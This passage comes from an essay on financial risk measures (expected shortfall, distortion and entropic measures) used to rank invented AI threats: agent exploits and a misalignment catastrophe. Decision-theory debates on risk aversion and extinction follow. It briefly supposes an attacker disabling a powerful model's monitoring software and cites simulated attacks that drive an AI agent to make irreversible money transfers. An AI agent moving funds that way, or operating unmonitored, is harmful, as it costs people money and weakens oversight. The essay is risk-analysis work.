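Subadditivity stops a bank from lowering its total capital requirement by splitting a risk into parts, which VaR permits. Similarly, if separate teams score the AI threats of agent exploits and misalignment with a coherent measure, the two threats together cannot score higher than the sum of the separate scores.

One objection is that the threats may be connected. For instance, an attacker might disable the software that monitors a powerful model, making a catastrophe more likely. Suppose that Threat B's probability of 0.005 excludes this possibility, and that in a year when Threat A's loss reaches 1,000, there is a 50% chance that it sets off the catastrophe. Threat B's true probability is then about 0.01 and its expected loss about 100, so the combined expected loss of the two threats is about 173 rather than 123.

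Merging the two threats appears to raise the total only because the estimate for Threat B was wrong. Subadditivity compares the score of a total with the sum of the scores of its parts in the same world, where each part already includes whatever the other triggers. Read this way, it holds for every coherent measure, however closely the threats are linked. The guarantee does not apply when separate teams each assume the other's threat does not exist.

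Two disasters in one year might also do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, because one would hamper recovery from the other. An analyst has to add that extra damage to one of the threats or list it separately.

Subadditivity allows the score of the total to equal the sum of the scores, so it also doesn't imply that having several threats spreads the risk. If two copies of Threat B always strike together, their combined loss is 0 or 20,000, and both the expected loss and the largest loss are double those of one copy. Majumdar and Pavone add an axiom that the score of the total must equal the sum of the scores when two costs always rise and fall together. They explain subadditivity with an example of two robots, one of which makes up for the other's failure. Two AI agents built on the same model may not provide this protection, since a malicious instruction that works on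 one will probably work on the other.

Making failures independent doesn't always reduce risk either. Suppose two independent developers, each serving half the world, replaced the one that poses Threat B. If each could cause only half the damage, the chance of losing the full 10,000 would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40,000. But if a single misaligned system is enough to cause a global catastrophe, each developer could still cause the full damage, and the chance of catastrophe would roughly double. The axiom is compatible with both cases, and whether diversification works depends on facts about AI systems that can't be derived from any axiom.

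One objection to subadditivity remains. Two copies of Threat B that always strike together are equivalent to one threat of twice the size, so subadditivity requires the larger threat to score at most twice as much as one copy. Anyone who thinks a loss of 20,000 is more than twice as bad as a loss of 10,000 must therefore reject both subadditivity and homogeneity, or change the scale used to measure losses.

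### Convex risk measures

Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, introduced a wider class that leaves room for this view. A convex risk measure keeps monotonicity and translation invariance but replaces the other two axioms with convexity:

ρ(*λL*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*L*₂) ≤ *λ*ρ(*L*₁) + (1 − *λ*)ρ(*L*₂), for *λ* between 0 and 1.

Convexity requires that half of one loss plus half of another score no higher than the average of their two scores. It preserves the principle that spreading a risk should do no harm, but allows doubling a loss to more than double its score. A convex measure that also satisfies homogeneity is coherent.

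The standard example is the entropic risk measure,

ρ(*L*) = (1/*θ*) log E[*e*^(*θL*)],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average and *θ* sets how strongly large losses dominate. As *θ* approaches 0 the score approaches the expected loss, and as *θ* grows it approaches the largest possible loss. With *θ* at 0.0001, the invented threats score as follows.

| | Threat A | Threat B | Ranks first |
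|---|---|---|---|
| Losses as given | 74 | 86 | B |
| All losses divided by 10 | 7.3 | 5.3 | A |

The ranking now depends on the size of the losses, as it seemed it should in the example of the company and the world. The measure also accounts for links between threats. Two independent copies of Threat B score 171, the sum of their separate scores, but two copies that always strike together score 314. But someone has to choose another number, *θ*, and the ranking depends on that choice. With *θ* at 0.00001 instead, Threat A would rank first at full size, by 73 to 53.

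Another reason to take this measure seriously is that it satisfies the independence condition from expected utility theory, so mixing each of two threats with the same third one leaves their order unchanged. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) studies a family of translation-invariant measures and shows that a condition of this kind singles out the entropic measure. It also shows that only expected loss satisfies both this condition and positive homogeneity.

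The largest possible loss is a coherent measure that violates independence. It ranks Threat B above Threat A, but the two tie if a coin toss decides whether each threat is replaced by a certain loss of 10,000. So a person who accepts translation invariance and finds independence compelling must either rank by expected loss or give up coherence.

### The worst average over several models

Coherent measures have another description, which involves no bank capital. Apart from some technical conditions, every coherent measure has the form

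ρ(*L*) = the largest value of E*_Q_*[*L*] over all *Q* in a set 𝒬,

where each *Q* is a probability model, meaning a complete assignment of probabilities to the outcomes, and E*_Q_*[*L*] is the expected loss under that model. Mathematicians call this the dual representation. To use it, an analyst computes the expected loss under every model in the set and keeps the worst result.

Three of the axioms are easy to check, because they hold for the expected loss under each model and taking the largest value preserves them. Subadditivity holds because each threat is scored under the model that is worst for it, which may not be the model that is worst for the total. The sum of the two scores is therefore at least as high as the score for the total.

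Suppose the set contains two models. One is the invented example as given, and the other differs only in that Threat B has a probability of 0.01. Threat A scores 73 under both. Threat B scores 50 under the first and 100 under the second, so its overall score is the larger value, 100, and it ranks first. Threat B would also rank first if its probability were above the break-even value of 0.0073 in just one model and zero in all the others.

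The familiar measures differ only in which models they include. Expected loss uses a single model, and the largest possible loss uses every model that gives no weight to impossible outcomes. Expected shortfall at 95% is between the two and uses every model that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the original model does. The axioms do not determine which set to use, although the ranking depends on that choice.

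This description also gives coherence a justification that does not depend on reserves. Föllmer and Weber relate it to work by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who weakened the independence condition so that it applies only when the option mixed into both sides does not depend on the uncertain state of the world. They also assumed that people dislike unknown probabilities. People who meet these and a few more basic conditions rank options by the worst expected disutility over a set of models. The scores here are in disutility rather than dollars, so a loss that makes recovery impossible can already count for more than its dollar value. Whether using such a set is a good response to unknown probabilities is a separate question.

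A convex measure has a similar form, but the analyst subtracts a penalty from each model's expected loss before picking the worst result. Less believable models can have higher penalties. If the model that gives Threat B a probability of 0.01 had a penalty of 30, Threat B would score 70 instead of 100, and Threat A, still at 73, would rank first.

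## The case for expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (ES) at 95% is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. To compute it at a level *p*, an analyst averages the quantiles beyond that level:

ES*ₚ*(*L*) = 1/(1 − *p*) × ∫ VaR*_q*(*L*) d*q*, with *q* running from *p* to 1.

For the two invented threats, the integral is a short sum. Threat A's worst 5% of years consist of the 1% with a loss of 1,000 and another 4% with a loss of 200. Threat B's worst 5% of years consist of the 0.5% with a catastrophe and another 4.5% with no loss.

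- Threat A: (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 200) / 0.05 = 360
- Threat B: (0.005 × 10,000 + 0.045 × 0) / 0.05 = 1,000

Threat B ranks first under expected shortfall, although Threat A ranked first under expected loss, by 73 to 50. Expected shortfall leaves out losses in ordinary years and counts only each threat's worst 5% of cases, which account for 18 of Threat A's 73 and all of Threat B's 50. Dividing by 0.05 then multiplies both figures by 20, which doesn't change the ranking. The break-even probability of the catastrophe falls from 0.0073 to 0.0018, so Threat B ranks first as long as the catastrophe is likelier than about 1 in 560.

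### A shortcut that fails

People often describe ES as the average loss given that the loss is at least the VaR. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) showed that this description works for losses that vary continuously but can fail when a single loss value has a sizeable probability, as is the case for both invented threats.

Threat A has a 95% VaR of 200 and causes a loss of 200 or more in 10% of years, so the shortcut averages over the worst 10% of years instead of the worst 5%. This gives (0.09 × 200 + 0.01 × 1,000) / 0.10 = 280. Threat B's VaR is 0, and every year has a loss of at least 0, so the shortcut averages over all years and gives the expected loss, 50. Threat A ranks first again.

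Counting only losses strictly above the VaR doesn't help. Threat A would score 1,000 and Threat B 10,000, but Threat B would still score 10,000 if its probability were one in a billion.

The shortcut also violates subadditivity. Suppose eleven independent developers each pose a copy of Threat B. The shortcut scores each developer at 50, which adds up to 550, but scores the eleven together at about 10,250. ES scores each at 1,000, which adds up to 11,000, and the eleven together at about 10,270. Forecasts of catastrophe are usually lumpy, because a forecaster gives one probability that the catastrophe happens and assigns the remaining probability to no loss. Anyone who scores such a forecast with software written for trading losses should check which formula the software uses.

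### Severity and optimisation

Acerbi and Tasche prove that ES, computed properly, is coherent even when the distribution is discontinuous. They also show that ES is the same as conditional value at risk (CVaR), a name common in engineering.

Unlike VaR, ES depends on how bad the worst cases are. If Threat B's possible loss doubled to 20,000, its ES at 95% would double to 2,000. ES also changes gradually with the confidence level, rising for Threat B from 1,000 at 95% to 10,000 at 99.5%, while VaR jumps suddenly.

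ES is also convenient for choosing between plans. The mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev showed that

ES*ₚ*(*L*) = the smallest value, over all *η*, of *η* + E[max(*L* − *η*, 0)] / (1 − *p*).

The formula can be read as setting aside a reserve *η* before the year begins and then paying 20 times the amount by which losses exceed it. The ES is the lowest expected total cost that any reserve can achieve. For Threat A, the expected total cost is 510 with a reserve of 50, 360 with a reserve of 200, and 1,000 with a reserve of 1,000. A reserve of 200 is the cheapest choice, so the ES is 360. For Threat B, the cheapest reserve is 0, which gives an ES of 1,000.

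A computer can search for the reserve and the division of a security budget that together minimise expected shortfall. If each extra dollar of defence prevents less loss than the dollar before, the problem is convex, so a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. When minimising VaR, such a plan may not be the best one.

### Why bank regulators adopted it

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, confirmed in 2016 that ES at 97.5% would replace VaR at 99% as the standard measure of market risk. *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall* (Wang and Zitikis, 2020) quotes the official reason for the change, a "more prudent capture" of tail risk during market stress.

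Although the new level is lower than the old one, the two scores are almost equal for losses that follow a bell curve, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The change matters mainly for losses with longer tails, and it reverses the ranking of the invented threats.

| | Threat A | Threat B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 99% (old rule) | 200 | 0 | A |
| ES at 97.5% (new rule) | 520 | 2,000 | B |

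The Basel decision is only a modest precedent for ranking AI threats. The committee wanted to set reserves against trading losses, which banks measure over days and have long records of. It did not have to decide whether a frequent loss matters more than a possible catastrophe.

### What singles it out

Many measures are coherent, so coherence alone is no reason to choose ES. Wang and Zitikis gave a reason by proving that, apart from a scaling factor, only ES satisfies four conditions. These are monotonicity, the requirement that a score depend only on the loss distribution, and two conditions they call "prudence" and "no reward for concentration". Subadditivity follows from these four, so it is not a separate condition.

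Prudence requires that if a series of approximate losses gets closer and closer to the true loss, and their scores settle on some value, that value is no lower than the true score. Otherwise an analyst could use an excellent approximation and still badly underestimate the risk.

Expected loss violates prudence when large gains are possible. If the systems behind Threat B also had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a benefit of 100 million, on the same scale as the losses, their expected loss would be 50 − 100 = −50, a net benefit. Repeatedly making the benefit a thousand times larger and a thousand times less likely leaves the expected loss at −50, even though the systems become practically indistinguishable from Threat B alone, whose expected loss is 50. ES at 95% is 1,000 throughout, because the benefit never falls among the worst 5% of cases. *Distortion Risk Measures* (Amarante and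 Liebrich, 2023) interprets prudence as a limit on using large speculative gains to offset losses.

This matters for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, but less for ranking threats that can only do harm. A theorem in *On Prudence of Risk Measures* (Gao, Leung and Xanthos, 2026) implies that expected loss is also prudent if losses have a fixed lower bound, such as 0. Expected loss also satisfies the other three conditions, so the four conditions give no reason to prefer ES to expected loss for threats like A and B.

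"No reward for concentration" concerns losses that occur together. A regulator picks a stress event, such as a financial crisis. If two losses both take their largest values in that event, the score for the pair must equal the sum of the separate scores. Wang and Zitikis give an example from 2009, when the S&P 500, the Nasdaq and the Dow Jones had their six worst days on the same dates. Someone who held all three indices had not spread the risk of those days, so they should get no credit for diversification.

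If threats A and B are independent, their combined ES at 95% is 1,346.5, slightly less than the sum of their separate values, 360 and 1,000. If a flaw in a widely used AI model caused both threats to have their worst 5% of cases in the same years, the combined ES would be exactly 1,360, regardless of which of those years had the catastrophe and which had the most expensive exploits. Most other coherent measures would still put the combined risk below the sum of the separate risks unless the two losses also rose and fell together within those years. This is a good reason to use ES when adding up risks that depend on one model, but a weaker reason to use it for ranking, which doesn't require a total.

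Amarante and Liebrich arrive at ES in a second way. They study distortion measures, which average losses after reweighting the probabilities of exceeding each level. Among the coherent ones that ignore at least the mildest 95% of outcomes, ES at 95% always gives the lowest score. This might appeal to a bank, which would have to hold the least capital under ES, but someone worried about catastrophe might see ES as the most lenient of these cautious measures.

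### Two applications to AI

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) simulated a business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. The AI versions of these steps usually perform better but have a small chance of failing in an unusual way. The results below are in arbitrary units of cost or time.

| | Average | VaR at 95% | ES at 95% |
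|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| AI in the warehouse only | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| AI in all three steps | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |

Using AI everywhere is the safest option by VaR and the most dangerous by ES, while using it only in the warehouse is best on average. In a second simulation, which moves the business between working and failed states, using AI everywhere is the worst option on all three measures. Perrier chose the parameters for illustration, so the results do not show that real AI has this effect, but they do show that VaR can miss a new way of failing if it is rare enough.

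*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) simulates 500,000 customer sessions with an AI agent that can move money. Attackers target 3% of the sessions. Without safeguards, the expected loss is $1,775 a session, but the 99.9% quantile is $373,084, or 210 times as much. That ratio is 14 for Threat A and 200 for Threat B. Losses from a single session can therefore be as lopsided as those from Threat B, even if the yearly total for all agent exploits looks more like Threat A.

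The two researchers, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, then set a limit of $2,500 on financial loss and added safeguards. In the simulation, people reviewed some of the agent's actions and could reverse others. With enough safeguards, the VaR at 99% fell from about $17,000 to below the limit, but the ES at 99%, which started at about $166,000, never did.

The reason is that the agent can make irreversible transfers, typically of about $80,000. Human review makes these transfers rarer but no smaller. Once they happen in fewer than 1% of sessions, they may no longer affect the VaR at 99%. But review alone could not reduce their probability below about 0.066%, and at that rate a loss of $80,000 still adds about $5,300 to the ES. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the agent must not be able to make such transfers at all.

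They also compared the reserves that fleets of agents would need against recoverable losses. An agent on its own needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, because their losses average out. If the 256 agents share one underlying model, each needs $782, because their losses tend to occur at the same time. These figures are also illustrative, but the shared model is a realistic case of the concentration that ES is meant to penalise.

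### The level and the losses below it

The definition of ES does not specify what share of the worst cases to average, such as 10% or 1%. For the invented threats, the ranking is the same at every level in common use.

| Level | ES of Threat A | ES of Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 280 | 500 |
| 95% | 360 | 1,000 |
| 97.5% | 520 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Threat A ranks first only at levels below 46%. But if Threat B's probability were 0.001 instead of 0.005, Threat A would rank first at 95% and Threat B at 99.5%, so someone would have to justify the choice of level.

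Wang and Zitikis offer one way to choose the level. In their theorem, it equals 1 minus the probability of the regulator's stress event, so a regulator preparing for an event with a 2.5% probability should use 97.5%. A financial crisis is an obvious event to pick for a bank. AI regulators have no equivalent and would probably find it as hard to agree on an event as on a level.

A more serious objection is that ES does not measure losses outside the tail. Suppose agent exploits got much worse, so that Threat A cost 200 instead of 50 in an ordinary year. Its expected loss would rise from 73 to 208, but its ES at 95% would still be 360. An organisation that ranked only by ES would see no benefit in preventing the extra losses.

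Banks avoid this problem by covering expected losses through pricing and provisions, and holding capital against the rest. A ranking needs a single score, but that score can combine ES and expected loss. In *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) replace "no reward for concentration" with a less restrictive condition, aversion to concentrated risks, and find that the measures that satisfy it are functions of ES and expected loss.

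A weighted average is the simplest such function. With equal weights, Threat A scores 216.5 and Threat B scores 525. A weight of more than about 3.5% on ES at 95% is enough to rank Threat B first, which reverses the ranking by expected loss.

ES does not solve the problem of tiny probabilities. Any threat that causes losses in fewer than 5% of years has an ES at 95% of exactly 20 times its expected loss. Two such threats therefore rank in the same order under both measures, and a one-in-a-billion threat can still rank first if its possible loss is large enough. Under ES, it can even outrank Threat A with only about a quarter of the probability it would need under expected loss.

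### Checking the forecasts

Banks have to backtest their risk models, which means comparing past forecasts with what happened. Backtesting VaR is simple, because losses should exceed the 95% VaR on about 5% of days. *Risk* magazine's *Expected shortfall* (2014) reports that critics said ES could not be backtested, and that regulators went ahead with ES anyway.

The critics' argument relied on a property called elicitability. A quantity is elicitable if some penalty for wrong forecasts makes it best, on average, to report the true value. Squared error works for the average loss and a different penalty works for VaR, but no penalty works for ES alone.

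Threat B shows why ES is not elicitable. Its ES at 95% is 1,000, the same as for a certain loss of 1,000. If ES were elicitable, a forecaster facing either one would minimise the average penalty by reporting 1,000. That would still be the best report if a coin toss decided which of the two the forecaster faced, because the average penalty for any report would be halfway between its averages in the two cases. But the ES of the coin toss is (0.0025 × 10,000 + 0.0475 × 1,000) / 0.05 = 1,450. The same example shows that ES violates the independence condition.

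The statisticians Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel answered the critics in 2016 by proving that ES is elicitable together with VaR. A forecaster who reports both numbers can be scored with a penalty that is lowest, on average, for the true pair. The reserve formula helps explain why. Once the VaR is known, the ES is the average of a cost that anyone can calculate after seeing the loss, and averages are elicitable. Wang and Zitikis also cite a result that ES is the only coherent distortion measure elicitable together with the VaR at the same level.

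This settles the objection in principle, but a useful test still needs enough bad outcomes. Only about six of a bank's 250 trading days a year fall in the worst 2.5%. An insurer that recorded daily losses from agent exploits could run the same kind of test.

Backtesting is nearly useless for Threat B under any measure. A 20-year record would have a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case the estimates of both ES and expected loss would be 0, even though expected loss is elicitable.

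## The case for distortion measures

Expected shortfall at 95% gives every case in the worst 5% the same extra weight and gives all other cases none. A distortion measure replaces that sharp boundary with a curve, so that the weight can rise gradually towards the worst cases while ordinary years still count. The curve is a function *g* that turns each exceedance probability into a weight. It starts at *g*(0) = 0, ends at *g*(1) = 1 and never falls in between. For a loss that cannot be negative, the score is

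ρ*_g*(*L*) = ∫ *g*(*S*(*x*)) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 upwards and *S*(*x*) = P(*L* > *x*).

The integral cuts a loss into layers and multiplies the thickness of each layer by the weight of the chance that the loss gets past it. Threat A always costs the first 50, costs the next 150 with probability 0.10, and costs the last 800 with probability 0.01. Threat B has a single layer of 10,000, with probability 0.005. The scores are therefore:

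- Threat A: 50 × *g*(1) + 150 × *g*(0.10) + 800 × *g*(0.01)
- Threat B: 10,000 × *g*(0.005)

Expected loss, VaR and ES are all distortion risk measures (Yin and Zhu, 2015, *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics*). The table compares their distortion curves with three others.

| Measure | *g*(*s*) | Threat A | Threat B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | *s* | 73 | 50 | A |
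| VaR at 95% | 1 if *s* > 0.05, otherwise 0 | 200 | 0 | A |
| ES at 95% | *s*/0.05, but at most 1 | 360 | 1,000 | B |
| Square root | √*s* | 177 | 707 | B |
| Wang transform, λ = 1 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(*s*) + 1) | 182 | 575 | B |
| Ignore the worst 1% | (*s* − 0.01)/0.99, but at least 0 | 64 | 0 | A |

The Wang transform, named after the actuary Shaun Wang, shifts each probability by λ standard deviations along a bell curve, whose cumulative probability is Φ. For losses that follow a bell curve, the score is the average plus λ standard deviations, according to *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026). For Threat B, the transform turns a probability of 0.005 into a weight of 0.058. The square root gives 0.071, about 14 times the original probability.

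A distortion can therefore favour either threat. Even a mild one can put Threat B first. Any power *s*^β with β below about 0.91 does so, as does a Wang transform with λ above about 0.18. But a curve that discards the worst 1% of cases reduces Threat B's measured risk to zero, so ranking the threats requires an argument for a particular curve as well as for distortion measures in general.

### Concave curves and Kusuoka's theorem

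Yin and Zhu cite a proof that a distortion measure is coherent if and only if *g* is concave, meaning that the curve never gets steeper as *s* rises. A concave curve gives the most weight per unit of probability to the rarest layers of loss. Requiring coherence therefore allows the square root and the Wang transform with a positive λ, but rules out VaR and the rule that ignores the worst 1%.

The rule that ignores the worst 1% has the same defect as VaR. Three independent developers who each pose a copy of Threat B score 0 separately but about 50 together.

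Concave curves also avoid two weaknesses of ES. First, ES leaves out ordinary years, whereas the square-root score would rise from 177 to 280 if Threat A caused a loss of 200 instead of 50 in those years. Second, ES can miss differences within the tail, as an example by Yin and Zhu shows. One risk has a 2.5% chance of losing 500 and a 37.5% chance of losing 100. Another has a 1% chance of losing 1,100 and a 39% chance of losing 100. Both have an expected loss of 50, a 95% VaR of 100 and a 95% ES of 300, although the second can lose more than twice as much. Their square-root scores differ, at about 126 for the first and 163 for the second.

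Distortion measures are still close relatives of ES. In 2001 the mathematician Shigeo Kusuoka proved that every coherent measure that depends only on the loss distribution is built from ES at different levels. Pichler and Shapiro (2012), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, write the result, which needs some technical conditions, in this form:

ρ(*L*) = the largest value of ∫ ES*ₚ*(*L*) dμ(*p*) over all μ in a set 𝓜.

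Each μ is a mixture, which gives the levels *p* weights that add up to 1. ES at level 0 is the expected loss. Pichler and Shapiro show that a measure with a continuous concave *g* needs only one mixture. When *g* is the square root, that mixture puts half the weight on expected loss, about 11% on ES at levels of 95% and above, and the remaining 39% on ES at the levels in between. The equally weighted average of expected loss and ES at 95% is also a distortion measure.

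Anyone who accepts the four axioms and agrees that only the loss distribution matters has to decide how much weight to put on each level of ES. People who can't settle on one mixture can keep several and use the highest score for each threat. If the set includes the square root and the Wang transform, Threat A scores 182 and Threat B scores 707.

A single mixture makes linked risks easier to add up. *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026) describes distortion measures as additive for losses that always rise and fall together. Under the square-root distortion, two copies of Threat B that always strike together score 1,414, twice the score of one copy, while two independent copies score 1,049.

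Distortion measures are also practical where data are plentiful. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses them to limit rare toxic outputs from language models. The method generates several answers to each prompt and discards those whose automatic toxicity rating exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold using a sample of answers that people have also rated, so that the chosen distortion measure of the human ratings stays below a target with high confidence. This works even if the automatic ratings are poor, but it needs a sample of bad answers, and nobody can collect such a sample of misalignment catastrophes.

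### Discounting small probabilities

Concave curves make the problem of tiny probabilities worse. Under expected loss, a one-in-a-million threat outranks Threat A only if its possible loss exceeds 73 million. Under the square root, 177,000 is enough, because the weight on one in a million is one in a thousand. (With a fat enough tail, the score can even be infinite when the expected loss is finite.)

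Treating very small probabilities as zero, as the rule that ignores the worst 1% does, would stop the devil's exchanges in Beckstead and Thomas's story, because at some point the ticket for a longer life would become worthless. But a distortion measure that does this cannot be coherent because, as Yin and Zhu note, a *g* that equals zero at any positive probability cannot be concave.

The remedy also has practical problems. Someone must choose the cut-off, and lowering it from 1% to 0.1% raises Threat B's score from 0 back to 40. A cut-off also rewards splitting a threat into pieces, as the example of the three developers shows. Finally, using a cut-off is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. A 1% cut-off ignores a 0.99% chance of losing everything, which implies that people should accept that chance to avoid a slightly more likely but far smaller loss.

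A much lower cut-off, such as one in a million, seems easier to defend. It would remove the most far-fetched threats and leave Threat B's score almost unchanged. It would still fail when many threats below the cut-off add up to a serious one, so an analyst would have to group related threats before applying it.

### Attitude to risk and the value of outcomes

The philosophical case for distortion measures begins with an objection to expected utility theory, which uses the shape of one function to represent both how bad each extra loss is and how much a person dislikes risk. The economist Menahem Yaari thought these were different things. A person might think that losing 200 is exactly twice as bad as losing 100, and still prefer a certain loss of 100 to a coin toss between losing 200 and losing nothing.

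*The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) treats value as linear in money and transforms the probabilities instead. Its independence condition mixes payments rather than probabilities, so that a person bears, for example, half the loss from each of two gambles. If X is worse than Y, then half of X plus half of Z must be at least as bad as half of Y plus half of Z, provided that the three losses rise and fall together. With a few more basic conditions, this leads to a distortion measure.

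The philosopher Lara Buchak went further and let both the value of outcomes and the probabilities bend. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that rational choice has three ingredients: utilities, probabilities and an attitude to risk. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, orders the outcomes from worst to best and computes

REU = the sum of *r*(chance of getting at least *uᵢ*) × (*uᵢ* − *uᵢ*₋₁),

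where *uᵢ* is the utility of outcome *i* and *r* is the person's risk function. The worst outcome counts in full, and each improvement on it counts according to *r*. In Buchak's example, a start-up offers a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than a dull job worth 4 for certain. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the start-up is worth only 3.10, so a cautious person takes the dull job.

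To apply this to losses, one sets *g*(*s*) = 1 − *r*(1 − *s*). If disutility is proportional to dollars, *r*(*p*) = *p*² ranks Threat B first, by 100 to 94, while *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5 ranks Threat A first, by 84 to 75. Both curves add much less weight to rare losses than the square root does, because raising *p* to the power *k* never multiplies the weight of a loss by more than *k*.

A result by the economist Matthew Rabin gives some support to distorting probabilities. Under expected utility, someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Almost nobody is that cautious. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt takes this as strong evidence that the shape of a utility function cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. A person with linear utility and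 *r*(0.5) = 0.47 would refuse the small gamble but accept the large one if the gain were at least about $1,130.

Even so, one can separate risk from value without a distortion. Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue in *What's in a u?* that expected utility can already do this. They imagine a second good that measures the value of money under certainty and whose amount never affects a person's choices between money gambles. The utility function then splits into one part that gives the value of money and another, which must be linear or exponential, that gives the attitude to pure risk. Applied to losses, the exponential version ranks threats as the entropic measure does if one replaces dollars with their disvalue. It therefore keeps the independence condition and gives up homogeneity, while a distortion does the reverse.

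Giving up independence means that adding the same independent risk to two options can change their ranking. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) proves that expected loss is the only distortion measure that avoids this. Under the square root, for example, Threat B scores 707 and ranks above a guaranteed loss of 700. If the world also faces an unrelated coin toss between losing 10,000 and losing nothing, the ranking reverses, because the guaranteed loss and the coin toss together score 7,771, while Threat B and the coin toss score 7,589. An analyst who uses a distortion measure therefore can't safely rank AI threats in isolation and has to consider what else might go wrong, though many people would accept that.

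### Risk aversion and human extinction

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) presents a more alarming consequence. Longtermists believe the most urgent priority is to give humanity a long and good future, and many work to prevent extinction. Pettigrew grants their view of what is good but replaces expected utility with Buchak's rule. His model has four possible futures, which he values in years of extremely happy human life.

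| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can do nothing, lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or raise it by the same amount. The other probabilities adjust in proportion. Under expected utility, preventing extinction is worth about a billion happy years, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

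With *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, the weight on the happy future falls to about 3 in 100 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises to 15 in 100 million. Misery counts almost five times as much as happiness, so making both futures likelier is bad, and the donor should hasten extinction. Pettigrew considers this degree of risk aversion moderate. Someone this risk-averse would rather have 35 units of a good for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing.

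Pettigrew then argues that even people who don't mind risk should make risk-averse choices when others bear the danger. In his example, a climber leads seven others, all roped together, and cannot consult them. Three of the eight would rather turn back than risk serious injury, and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests giving extra weight to the more cautious people in a group. Since most people seem to be risk-averse, choices on behalf of humanity should be too.

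Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He is undecided, and expects many readers to reject the longtermist's values or ethics instead. The result holds for any initial probability of extinction in his model, but it depends on other assumptions. At an exponent of 1.5, it fails if the long happy future is worth more than about 2.5 times what he assumed.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject each step of the argument. They attribute the climbers' case to a duty not to impose serious risks on people who have not consented. This also explains why a surgeon who doesn't know how cautious a patient is may still perform a risky but worthwhile operation if the patient agrees to it.

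They also doubt that future people's attitudes can guide choices that determine who will exist. Suppose a couple can have a child now who would grow up cautious and whose life would be a gamble between very happy and very unhappy. Or they can wait and have a different child, who would grow up to love risk and would certainly have a satisfactory life. The cautious child's attitude supports waiting and the risk-loving child's supports the gamble, so the attitude of whichever child they have implies that they should have had the other.

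Their most convincing reply is that other options are available. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. However much one dislikes risk, making good futures likelier is better than making extinction likelier if both reduce misery by the same amount. Realistic routes to extinction, such as a great war, could also make a miserable future more likely. This reply defeats the practical recommendation but does not refute Buchak's rule, which could still favour extinction if the only options were extinction and survival.

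The dispute matters for Threat B because its table counts a year without catastrophe as safe and scores it zero. In Pettigrew's model, the worst outcome is one in which humanity survives. If misalignment caused extinction, a risk-averse measure of the whole future might count that as an improvement. If misalignment left people alive but powerless and miserable, the same measure would rate it as far worse. The table's single entry of 10,000 doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

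### Who may choose the curve

An individual can adopt any reasonable attitude to risk, but a ranking for the public needs one *g* for everybody. Buchak proposes that when we don't know the attitudes of the people affected, we choose as if they had the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew finds this too strong, since a one-in-a-million chance that someone is very cautious would decide the matter. He prefers a weighted average that leans towards caution. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see no principled reason to lean either way. The even-handed alternatives they mention are to average all reasonable attitudes equally or to rank one option above another only if every reasonable attitude agrees.

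If the reasonable risk functions were *p*, *p*^1.5 and *p*², Buchak's default would use *p*² and put Threat B first, by 100 to 94. An equal average would put Threat A first, by 84 to 75. The unanimity rule would not rank the threats. The ranking can therefore depend as much on who decides, and how, as on the evidence about the threats.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think people generally have little reason to defer to others' attitudes to risk, but they allow a possible exception for elected representatives and legal proxies. A government that ranks AI threats comes close to that exception, but an AI company does not, so the company has a weaker claim to choose the curve for everyone its systems might harm.

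### Calibrating the curve

Market prices are one possible source of *g*. Wang (2002), in *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, interprets λ as the market price of risk, which is the extra return investors expect above a safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of the return. If shares were expected to earn 5 percentage points more than a safe deposit, with a standard deviation of 20 points, λ would be 0.25. Threat B would then rank first, by 100 to 88.

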